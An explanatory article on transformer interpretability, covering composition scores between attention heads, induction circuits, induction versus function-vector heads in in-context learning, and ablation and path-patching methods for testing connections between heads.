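What it measures is easiest to see when each matrix has rank one, meaning that it reads a single direction and writes a single direction. Let $W_{OV}^a = \sigma\, u v^T$, where $u$ and $v$ are vectors of length one. Head $a$ measures how much of $v$ is present at the source and writes that much of $u$, multiplied by a strength $\sigma$. Similarly, let $W_{QK}^b = \tau\, p q^T$, so that head $b$'s query reads direction $p$ and its key reads direction $q$. Then

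$$W_{QK}^b W_{OV}^a = \tau\sigma\, (q \cdot u)\, p v^T$$

The matrix $p v^T$ has norm 1, so the product has norm $\tau\sigma\,|q \cdot u|$. Dividing by the two norms, $\tau$ and $\sigma$, leaves $|q \cdot u|$, the absolute cosine of the angle between the direction written and the direction read. If $u = (1, 0)$ and $q = (0.6, 0.8)$, the score is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if $q$ were $(-0.6, 0.8)$, although the earlier head's output would then change the attention score in the opposite direction. Because the division cancels the strengths, a head that writes weakly can score as high as one that writes strongly.

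Real heads read and write up to 64 directions each. Yamagiwa and colleagues derive a formula for the squared score in this case. It amounts to a weighted average of the squared cosines between each direction written and each direction read, with weights proportional to the squared strengths of the two directions. Suppose a head writes one direction with strength 10 and another with strength 1, and a later head reads only the weaker one, with perfect alignment. The score is only about 0.10, because the stronger direction dominates the average.

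The formula also shows why scores between real heads tend to be small. In a 768-dimensional stream, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/768, so two randomly oriented heads score about 0.036. Two heads that use the same 64 dimensions, all with equal strength, still score only 0.125. Elhage and colleagues subtract the average for random matrices before plotting their scores. Most pairs of heads in their two-layer model scored below that average, so their directions overlapped less than chance would predict.

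### The corrected diagram

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues published a diagram of this model's composition scores. The only significant composition it showed was key composition between one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, and several induction heads in the second layer. They later found that a bug in their software had made the scores wrong.

The software was meant to speed up calculations with low-rank matrices. Moving a matrix from the end of a product to the beginning preserves the trace and the non-zero eigenvalues, and often makes the product much smaller. The software also moved matrices this way when computing the Frobenius norm, which the move can change. The matrix for key composition is $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, where the first two factors belong to the later head and the last two to the earlier one. The software instead computed the norm of $W_K W_O W_V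 W_Q^T$, or of $W_V W_Q^T W_K W_O$.

In the rank-one case, dividing either of these by the strengths gives $|q \cdot u|\,|v \cdot p|$. The extra factor, $|v \cdot p|$, compares what the earlier head copies with what the later head's query reads. It is large when the later head checks whether the information the earlier head moved matches what is at the current position. Induction heads do this with the previous token, so the faulty score was high for them and filtered out other kinds of composition.

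In the corrected diagram, the connection to the previous-token head was as important as before. The main addition was that two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the model had more composition than they had thought. The bug affected only this diagram, so their measurement of the virtual heads is still valid.

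### Why a high score shows only a possible connection

Even a correctly computed score describes only what the weights allow. It doesn't depend on where the earlier head attends or on what is in the text. Some heads frequently attend to a default token, often the first one, and copy almost nothing from it. Such a head may have a high score with a later head but send it almost nothing on most inputs.

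Softmax can also cancel the effect of a write that reaches a later head. If an earlier head raises the later head's attention score by 5 at every position, the attention weights stay the same, because only differences between scores matter. Even a change in those differences may have little effect. If "Mary" already scores 8 above the only other token, raising the gap to 10 moves its attention weight from 0.9997 to 0.99995.

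High scores can also arise by accident. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small each write to 64 dimensions, for a total of 9,216, twelve times as many as the stream has. Its 36,864 MLP neurons write to the same stream. These components cannot all use perpendicular directions, so some will overlap even if they are unrelated.

Composition scores have had mixed success. They work best in very small models, but even in a two-layer model, Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the score identified only one of two expected connections between previous-token heads and the main induction head. In GPT-2 small, Merullo and colleagues found that pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. The scores became much clearer when Merullo and colleagues split each matrix into its rank-one parts.

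As a different remedy, Yamagiwa and colleagues ignored the strengths and measured only how much the dimensions that one head writes overlap with those that another reads. They ranked all such pairs in GPT-2 small by this overlap and by the composition score, then tested how well the top of each ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would get about 0.25, the composition score averaged 0.265 and the overlap measure 0.395. The overlap measure still missed some established connections. The test also depends heavily on a single task, choosing between two names, so a measure could score lower for finding real connections that serve other tasks.

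Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compared the weights with what heads do on ordinary text. For each pair of heads, they added up the norms of the query, key and value products, without dividing by the norms of the separate matrices. They then measured how closely the sizes of the two heads' outputs rose and fell together across tokens, correcting for the overall size of the residual stream. Across all pairs, the correlation between the two quantities was −0.03 in GPT-2 small, 0.00 in Pythia-160M and 0.075 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was higher in some parts of the models, reaching 0.40 in the first third of Pythia's layers. So one can't tell from these norms alone which heads will be active together. The comparison doesn't show which connections the models use, because two heads can be active together when they respond to the same input.

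Running the model on relevant prompts doesn't remove the problem either. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that feed into each head of GPT-2 small on sentences with a repeated name. When the ranking includes layer 0, two heads in that layer that detect repeated words almost always rank at or near the top. They also do so on sentences without a repeated name, because they write at every position. Their high rank therefore isn't evidence that they pass on information about the repetition.

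### Interference weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured how common accidental connections are in a trained transformer. They define interference weights as virtual weights that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour and exist only because the model has to fit many connections through a narrow residual stream.

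Their model has one layer, four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a stream of 256 dimensions. Its MLP neurons each respond to several unrelated things, so they trained a transcoder, which replaces the MLP layer with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then multiplied out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. This turned the model's 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. With a correction for the transcoder's errors, the expanded version gives the same outputs as the original.

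The training text contains the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model completes by predicting "E" after "IN". But the largest virtual weight from "IN" directly to the logits favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight can only make the predictions worse. If the model could set each weight separately, making this one large would have no benefit. But the nearly 17 million direct weights from one token to another all come from vectors of 256 numbers, so the model can't change one without changing others.

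Turner and colleagues scored the virtual weights in two ways. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to the logit of some token, it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\left[ s^2\, p\,(1-p) \right]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source, $p$ is the probability that the model gives the token, and the average is over about 537 million tokens of text. A large weight can have almost no effect if other paths make its token very unlikely whenever the source is active. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is an example. Its effectiveness is about a thousandth of that of the most effective weights from "IN", and ranking by effectiveness instead of size puts "E" in second place, behind "T".

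A weight's helpfulness is how much removing it raises the model's loss, or prediction error, on average. A negative value means the model predicts better without it. Helpfulness is the more direct measure of whether a weight belongs to a useful circuit, but it takes far more computation, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights over a billion tokens.

They found helpful and harmful weights at every size, so the size of a virtual weight doesn't reliably distinguish a useful connection from interference. Large weights can be helpful, as they were for a feature that responds to Chinese text, where the largest favoured parts of Chinese characters. Effectiveness was a better guide. In their samples, the most effective helpful weight within each type of connection was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one, although helpful and harmful weights were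 mixed at moderate effectiveness.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 1%. Removing 85% raised it by 0.07 nats. So most of the connections one could read off the weights have little effect on the loss. But too many remain to make a simple circuit. In the random sample, 47.6% of the weights had positive average helpfulness, and even a stricter count that excludes uncertain cases leaves tens of millions of helpful weights, many times the number of parameters in the original model. Most of them help very little. Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.43% of the virtual weights would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness, but preserving 99% would take 13.6%.

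These percentages depend on the choice of features, and Turner and colleagues think better features might give a much sparser picture. A one-layer model also has no composition between heads, so the study doesn't measure how many high composition scores in GPT-2 small are accidental. It does show that training can leave large, useless virtual weights, and heads in deeper models communicate through the same kind of narrow stream. Neither measure scales easily to large models, where researchers test particular connections by changing what passes along them.

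## How does the induction circuit work?

The best-understood example of key composition is the induction circuit, which continues a sequence that has appeared before. If token A is followed by token B, and A later appears again, the circuit raises the logit of B. It needs two attention heads. A previous-token head in an early layer records the preceding token at each position. An induction head in a later layer uses that record to attend to the token after the earlier A, and copies it. Elhage and colleagues worked out how the two heads interact from the weights of their two-layer attention-only model.

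### A B C A by hand

Suppose a model reads a start token and then A B C A, and has to predict the next token. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the residual stream has three separate blocks of coordinates. The first holds the current token, the second is empty at first, and the third is the only one the unembedding reads. Real models use directions, which may overlap, rather than separate blocks, but the steps are the same.

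The previous-token head attends one position back, which it can do using position information alone. It copies the first block at that position into the second block at the current position, so it writes A at B's position, B at C's position, and C at the final A's position.

The induction head is in the next layer. Its query reads the first block at the final A, and its keys read the second block at every position. Let $c_i$ be the first block at position $i$ and $p_j$ the second block at position $j$. The dot product of two blocks is 1 if they hold the same token and 0 if they don't. With an arbitrary strength of 5, the head's attention score is

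$$5\; c_i \cdot p_j \;=\; 5\; c_i \cdot c_{j-1}$$

because the previous-token head has set $p_j$ to $c_{j-1}$. From the final A, the scores are:

| | Start | A | B | C | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First block (current token) | start | A | B | C | A |
| Second block (previous token) | start | start | A | B | C |
| Score | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.974 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

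Only B's position has A in its second block, so it gets almost all of the attention. The head's OV matrix then copies each position's first block into the third block at the final A, weighted by attention. If each token's logit is ten times its amount in the third block, the logits are 9.7 for B, 0.13 for A and 0.07 for C. If B comes next, its query will match C's position, where the second block holds B, and the circuit will predict C. The circuit can repeat a long sequence this way, one token at a time.

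A single attention layer can't perform induction, because without composition the score for attending to B can't depend on the token before B. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies the smallest standard model that can, which has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. Some induction heads in GPT-2 locate B using the position of the earlier A instead of a record of previous tokens.

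### The bars for the two heads

In a chart for the logit difference between B and C, the induction head's bar is about 9.7. The previous-token head's bar is zero because, at the final A, that head writes C into the second block, which the unembedding doesn't read. In a real model the unembedding might read a little of that block, giving the head a small bar. But the bar would still leave out the head's important write, which is at B's position, because the chart splits up only the stream at the final position.

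Without the previous-token head, the second block would be empty everywhere. The induction head would score every position equally and give each a fifth of its attention. B and C would each get a logit of 2, and A would get 4 because it appears twice. The logit difference between B and C would fall from 9.7 to zero, and the model would predict A. The previous-token head therefore has a total effect of 9.7 and a direct effect of zero.

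Gradient-based methods, which estimate importance from the effect of a very small change, can also miss this head, because such a change hardly moves an attention weight that is already close to 1. Elhage and colleagues warn that these methods could therefore hide the role of the token before the one an induction head attends to.

### Evidence from a two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues supported this account with several checks. In one, they gave the model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, and found that the suspected induction heads attended to the token after an earlier copy of the current one. Using random tokens rules out the simpler explanation that these heads attend to any earlier token that often follows the current one in ordinary text, as many heads in one-layer models do. But attention patterns alone don't show how a head found the right place, or whether it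 raises the logit of the token it attends to.

A head's weights provide evidence of whether it copies the tokens it attends to. Multiplying its OV matrix by the embedding and unembedding matrices gives a table $M$, which lists how much attending to each token raises or lowers the logit of every token. An eigenvector of $M$ is a combination of tokens that $M$ maps to a multiple of itself, and the multiple is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, attending to that combination raises the logits of the same combination, which is a form of copying. Random matrices have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so if nearly all of $M$'s eigenvalues are positive, the head probably copies.

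The same test works for matching. Through the previous-token head, the induction head's QK matrix compares the current token with the token before each source position. Positive eigenvalues here mean that the attention score tends to rise when the two tokens match. All the induction heads in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. This is evidence against their attending to the right token but lowering its logit, and against the previous-token head reducing their attention to matches.

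Elhage and colleagues first noticed these heads for their strong composition with the previous-token head, but this didn't guarantee the matching result. A composition score has no sign, so a strong connection could have had negative eigenvalues. The software behind their original scores was faulty, but it too measured only size, so the same reasoning applies.

Positive eigenvalues don't prove that a head copies every token. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and

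$$M = \begin{bmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ -3 & 4 \end{bmatrix}$$

where each column gives the effect of attending to one token. The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers its own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the same total as the diagonal entries, which are the tokens' effects on themselves, so they show only that the head copies on average. Copying is also common in other heads. In a one-layer model, which can't have induction heads, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of 12 heads had mostly positive OV eigenvalues.

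Elhage and colleagues also had to consider whether the previous-token head acts through value composition. At B's position the second block holds A, so an induction head that copied that block would favour A instead of B. They found that paths through pairs of heads contributed little, which is evidence against value composition but doesn't test key composition. They call the induction heads "totally reliant" on the previous-token head, but none of these checks removed that head's output from the keys. Other researchers later tested induction heads more strictly with a method called causal scrubbing.

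### Induction heads during training

Reading the circuit from the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers, so in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens. An induction head has to both match prefixes and copy. Its prefix-matching score is the average share of its attention that goes to the token after the earlier copy of the current token. Its copying score measures how much it raises the logit of the token it attends to. In models with more than 16 layers, they found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores. Judged by attention alone, these would have been misclassified as induction heads.

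Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters to find out whether induction heads explain in-context learning. They measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the typical probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

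The changes in individual predictions fit the circuit. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To go beyond timing, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key one position back:

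$$k_j' = \alpha\, k_j + (1-\alpha)\, k_{j-1}$$

Training sets the mixing weight $\alpha$, which lies between 0 and 1. In the A B C A example, the key at B can now include A without a previous-token head. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that the difficulty of shifting keys had limited in-context learning, though a large model could still have other mechanisms.

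Removing heads gave the strongest evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from these heads. The results are fairly easy to interpret there, because only heads can bring in information from earlier tokens and their contributions to the logits are nearly additive. In a model with MLP layers, an MLP layer may combine what several heads supply. Removing one head can then disrupt the layer even if the head had no real role in what it computes, or have little effect because another head supplies enough. Olsson and colleagues considered their evidence from small models with MLP layers only suggestive.

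Olsson and colleagues did not test the effect of removing attention heads from their largest models, and they had at most 15 snapshots of each model during training. With so few snapshots, seeing two changes appear between the same two snapshots is weaker evidence that they are related. Other kinds of composition might also form at the same time, and large models have more heads available for them. They therefore described their evidence for large models as correlational.

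### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

A lower loss later in a text is different from learning a task from examples. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo", which it can't copy from the prompt. Much of the recent work is about whether induction heads matter for this kind of few-shot learning.

The main alternative is function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, researchers shuffle the answers among the examples so that the examples no longer show the task. They then replace one head's output with its average output on prompts with the correct answers, and measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer.

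*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models, and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. But the function-vector heads typically had induction scores in the 90th to 95th percentile. Removing induction heads may therefore also remove function-vector heads, which could explain why earlier studies that removed induction heads found large drops in few-shot accuracy.

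To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1–20% of a model's heads with their averages. When removing one kind, they kept any head that ranked in the top 2% of the other kind. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did much more. In the smallest model, the two kinds mattered about equally. The comparison doesn't show what heads that belong to both groups contribute, because neither removal includes them.

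On the loss measure that Olsson and colleagues used, removing induction heads instead had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as the models grew. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies therefore comes from using different measures.

Induction heads may still help function-vector heads to form, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training that later fell, but no head changed in the opposite direction. Few-shot accuracy also began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared. However, Yin and Steinhardt did not test their idea by intervening in training.

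In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text. For one of them, they left a token out of the loss if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared, since an induction head could have predicted it. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens. That model's accuracy at repeating random sequences was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying in the first 5,000 steps, so the lower accuracy was not just due to less training signal.

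On 34 tasks that require the model to produce an answer instead of copying one, the model with less copying scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. Some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When Şahin and colleagues excluded prompts where this happened, the model with less copying scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1%. Its few-shot ability also developed at about the same time as the ordinary model's, without the abrupt change in the loss. The model with less copying still had some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can do without them. But the results make it unlikely that few-shot learning depends on the burst of copying that Olsson and colleagues observed.

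When Şahin and colleagues computed the loss measure only at positions that copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model no longer showed a sudden jump, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. Most of the abrupt gain therefore seems to come from repeated text.

How much a model relies on each kind of head also depends on how developers build it. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, compared a standard 36-layer model with about 3 billion parameters to two alternatives. One started with four layers and grew by duplicating layers during training, and the other applied a block of eight layers twice. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more, while removing induction heads hurt more on the loss measure, as in Yin and Steinhardt's study. But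 the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the standard model did on both measures. Ten of the grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

Induction heads remain important for tasks that consist of continuing patterns in the prompt. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on artificial token sequences. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

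A single induction head often has a limited effect, even on copying. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with induction scores of 0.87 to 0.98 in all eight small models it tested, compared with about 0.01 for a random head. Zeroing the top-scoring head significantly reduced copying in three of the models, but had a weak or insignificant effect in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP layer next to the head did at least as much damage. GPT-2 may spread copying over many heads. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), Draye, Lei and colleagues retrained GPT-2 to use only 0.22% of its attention connections. Far fewer heads then accounted for its copying of a sequence of letters, and those heads had the typical induction pattern.

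### Copying tokens and copying words

The A B C A circuit moves one token at a time. Translation requires more than this, because a word may have three tokens in one language and two in another. Olsson and colleagues had already found a head in a 40-layer model that attended to the matching word in another language. On random tokens, this head had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of 0.20. They suggested that such heads match and copy more abstract features instead of exact tokens.

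In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that models have separate heads for copying individual tokens and whole words. The word "waxwing", for example, consists of the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word was due to appear a second time, they inserted a head's output from a prompt that contained the word into a run on a prompt that didn't. They then supplied "w" and measured whether "ax" became more probable as the next token. If it did, the head had probably carried the whole word and not just its first token. Heads that carry whole words, called concept induction heads, tend to attend to the last token of a word, while token induction heads attend to the next token to copy.

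In Llama-2-7b, removing the concept heads reduced accuracy on translation, synonyms and antonyms but did not affect exact copying. Removing the token heads stopped the model from copying nonsense, but it could still translate. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased sentences it would otherwise have copied word for word, and Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results overall, but the effects of removing token heads were less clear in Pythia-6.9b.

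Concept heads and function-vector heads overlap too. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept-copying score also had the highest function-vector score. But the two groups do different things. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of 80 concept heads from a prompt asking for "child" to be translated from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them while the model processed a prompt asking for another word to be translated from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads instead changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

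Function vectors may come from a more abstract kind of induction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "symbolic induction heads", which continue a pattern of abstract variables instead of particular tokens, and whose outputs can act as function vectors. If so, a head could contribute little to copying random tokens and still use a form of induction to identify the task.

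## How is a suspected connection between two heads tested?

The weights of an induction head show that its keys could read what a previous-token head writes. Researchers test whether they do so on a given text by changing the earlier head's output while the model runs and measuring how the prediction changes. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they replace the output with and how far they let the change spread through the model.

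### Removing a head's output

The simplest intervention is ablation, which replaces a head's output with something less informative. The replacement can be zero, the head's average output over many prompts, or its output on another prompt.

Replacing a head's output with zero removes everything the head writes, including the part that is the same on every prompt. Suppose a head writes 5 in some direction when a name has been repeated and 3 when none has, and training has set a later head's weights so that 4 is neutral. Replacing the output with its average, 4, removes the information about repetition. Replacing it with 0 also gives the later head a value further from neutral than any it normally receives, which may disrupt the model even on tasks unrelated to repetition. Wang and colleagues suggest this is a reason zeroing heads gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, and they used averages instead.

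An average preserves whatever is the same in all the prompts it was computed from. Averaging over sentences with a repeated name would have preserved the fact that a name repeats, so Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names, such as "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". They also computed a separate average for each sentence template, to keep information about grammar. But an average can still be a value that the head never writes, like the 4 in the example above.

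Replacing a head's output with its output from another prompt uses a value the head really produces and changes only the information that differs between the two prompts. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) compared this with a cruder replacement on prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", which GPT-2 small continues with another number 88.1% of the time. When they replaced all the attention heads' outputs with those from a run with random noise added to the number's embedding, the figure fell to 26.9%. When they used outputs from a prompt containing a different number, it stayed at 88.1%. The noise had removed the information that the token was a number, which they weren't trying to study.

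Zeroing remains common, partly because it needs no second prompt. Nadaf recommends it only when no matched prompt is available. In *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) zeroed about 3% of the heads in models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and accuracy on steps of logical reasoning fell to nearly zero. Zeroing the same number of random heads from the same layers did much less harm, so the choice of heads mattered. But the chosen heads might also write constant vectors that later components rely on, and zeroing would remove those too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that unnatural activations may explain part of the damage.

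### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a run on another prompt, which can show what information the component carries. For example, a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If a researcher inserts one component's output from a run on "The Louvre is in" and the logit of "Paris" rises relative to that of "Rome", the component carries information about the landmark. This test won't detect a component that only encodes that the answer should be a place, because its output is much the same on both prompts.

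The method measures a total effect, so a change in a later head doesn't show that the later head reads the earlier one directly. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two arrangements that the method can't distinguish. In one, component A affects C only through B. In the other, A affects C directly, while B also reads A and strengthens or weakens the effect.

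### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these cases. It changes what one head, the sender, contributes to a chosen input of another, the receiver, and holds the heads in between fixed. Testing whether the sender affects the receiver's query takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the original prompt and save the output of every head.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and save the sender's output.
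3. Run the original prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by the one from step 2 and all other heads' outputs frozen at their values from step 1. Record the query that the receiver would compute from the resulting residual stream.
4. Run the original prompt once more, changing only the receiver's query, which is set to the recorded one. Let the model recompute everything later, and measure the logit difference.

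In step 3, the heads between the sender and the receiver can't respond to the change. In step 4, the sender has its original output again, so only the receiver's query can change the answer. The procedure is the same for keys and values. If the receiver is the final residual stream, the test measures the sender's direct effect on the output, and step 3 is enough to find this effect.

In an example with invented numbers, two models, C and D, each have a copying head that raises each name's logit by four times its attention to that name, and nothing else affects those logits. On the sentence about Mary and John, the head's attention score for "Mary" is 3 higher than for either occurrence of "John", and the head gives no attention to other words. An earlier head, the sender, signals which name is repeated. In model C, 2 of the 3 points come from the copying head reading this signal directly,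 and the third comes through an intermediate head that also reads it. In model D, all 3 points come through the intermediate head. The counterfactual prompt has three different names, so the sender writes no signal.

| Run | Gap in attention scores | Attention to "Mary" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both models | 3 | 0.91 | 3.28 |
| Activation patching of the sender, both models | 0 | 0.33 | −1.33 |
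| Path patching, sender to copying head's query, model C | 1 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Path patching, sender to copying head's query, model D | 3 | 0.91 | 3.28 |

Activation patching gives the same result in both models. (The logit difference becomes negative because "John" appears twice and so gets two thirds of the attention.) Path patching lowers the logit difference by 2.67 in model C and leaves it unchanged in model D, where the copying head doesn't read the sender directly.

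The effects of separate paths need not add up to the total. In model C, patching only the route through the intermediate head lowers the logit difference by 0.98, and patching only the direct route lowers it by 2.67. These sum to 3.65, but patching the sender's whole output lowers the logit difference by 4.61. The totals differ because the softmax is nonlinear. When "Mary" is ahead by 3 points, losing the first point changes the softmax's output far less than losing the last.

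The effect on the logits also depends on how much the receiver's output influences the answer. If the copying head's output had no influence, the logits would not change even though the head's query had. One can then measure the receiver's attention instead, which falls from 0.91 to 0.58 in model C.

Some recent studies leave out the freezing. Nguyen and colleagues replaced the sender's output, let the heads in between respond, and inserted the receiver's changed output into a fresh run. This procedure would show a connection in both model C and model D. Nguyen and colleagues therefore describe the links in their graphs as causal dependencies, not as verified direct paths.

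### What counts as direct

A "direct" path in Wang and colleagues' procedure can run through MLP layers, because the model recomputes those in step 3 even though the other heads stay frozen. An MLP layer may convert the sender's output into a direction that the receiver reads, and the procedure doesn't examine that step. Freezing the MLP layers as well would test only what reaches the receiver unaltered through the residual stream, but it would miss any connection that needs the conversion. Running both versions would show how much the connection depends on the MLP layers. This matters for GPT-2 small, which could no longer choose the right name when Wang and colleagues removed all the MLP layers after the first.

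Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised the method so that researchers can specify exactly which paths to change. Take a model with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, which each add their output to the stream. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path, and each appearance can be given its own copy:

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Setting $x_3$ to the counterfactual input and the others to the original changes only what $f_1$ receives from $f_0$. An MLP layer can be its own block, so a direct path doesn't have to include it by default.

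They used this method to test the textbook account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. The account implies that an induction head's queries and values depend only on the token embeddings, and that its keys depend on the previous-token head. For each of these three inputs, they ran every path that the account treats as irrelevant on a random other text. On their scale, 100% means the loss stays the same on every token, and 0% means the account does no better than the claim that the induction heads don't matter. The values scored 64.1%, the queries 48.7% and the keys about 53%. Several first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so output another version of it. Letting the induction heads read that output too raised the score to 86.2% for values and 72.6% for queries. The textbook connections are real, but the model also uses routes that the account leaves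 out.

Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, object that testing one connection still mixes many paths. The sender's output reflects everything the sender has read, and the receiver's changed output can reach the logits by many routes. They instead follow a single path from the input embedding to the logits. If a change $\Delta m_a$ enters component $b$, whose normal input is $x_b$, the change they pass on is

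$$\Delta m_b = f_b(x_b + \Delta m_a) - f_b(x_b)$$

and they add it only to the input of the next component on the path.

Testing paths is difficult because their number grows exponentially with depth. Brunello and colleagues search backwards from the logits and extend only the partial paths whose effect exceeds a threshold. They used a benchmark that measures how far a circuit's performance is from the full model's. In GPT-2 small, their method tied with patching single connections, at 0.02. In Qwen-2.5, which has more layers, it did worse (0.57 against 0.49), perhaps because the search covered too few paths.

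Ordinary path patching also takes a lot of compute. GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head, and the later head in each pair has query, key and value inputs, which makes 28,512 possible connections. Even if one run per sender records the inputs of all receivers at once, step 4 requires a separate run for each connection and each pair of prompts. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 prompt pairs. They avoided testing every connection by working backwards from the logits and treating similar heads as a single receiver. Faster methods estimate the effects from gradients.

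### Choosing the counterfactual prompt

A patching experiment can detect only components whose outputs differ between the two prompts. The choice of counterfactual therefore determines what the experiment is about. For "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", changing the three names in different ways isolates different information:

| Names in the counterfactual | Right answer | What changes |
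|---|---|---|
| Anna, Peter, Peter | Anna | Which names appear, but not their pattern |
| John, Mary, John | Mary | The position of the answer, but not the answer |
| John, Mary, Mary | John | The answer, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | The answer and its position |
| Anna, Peter, Lucy | None | Which names appear, and whether one repeats |

A head that signals "the second name is the repeated one" writes the same thing for Anna, Peter, Peter as for the original, so patching with that prompt would miss it. Patching with Mary, John, Mary could find it. The second row can be useful even though the right answer is "Mary" in both prompts. If a head that carries only the position is patched from it, the rest of the model still processes the original sentence, so a later head may attend to the wrong place and copy "John".

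The prompts must also have the same number of tokens, or an output from one position will end up at a position with a different role, so studies of this task use single-token names.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) show how much the choice of altered prompt affects which heads activation patching finds. They looked for three heads in GPT-2 small that were already known to copy the answer to the output. When they changed only the last name, so that the other name repeated, activation patching found at most one of the three. When they replaced the first two names with random ones, nearly every version of the method found all three. A head that isn't found in one experiment may therefore still belong to the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend making small changes to the prompt when exploring, to narrow down what each component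 does, and varying everything in the hypothesis when confirming it.

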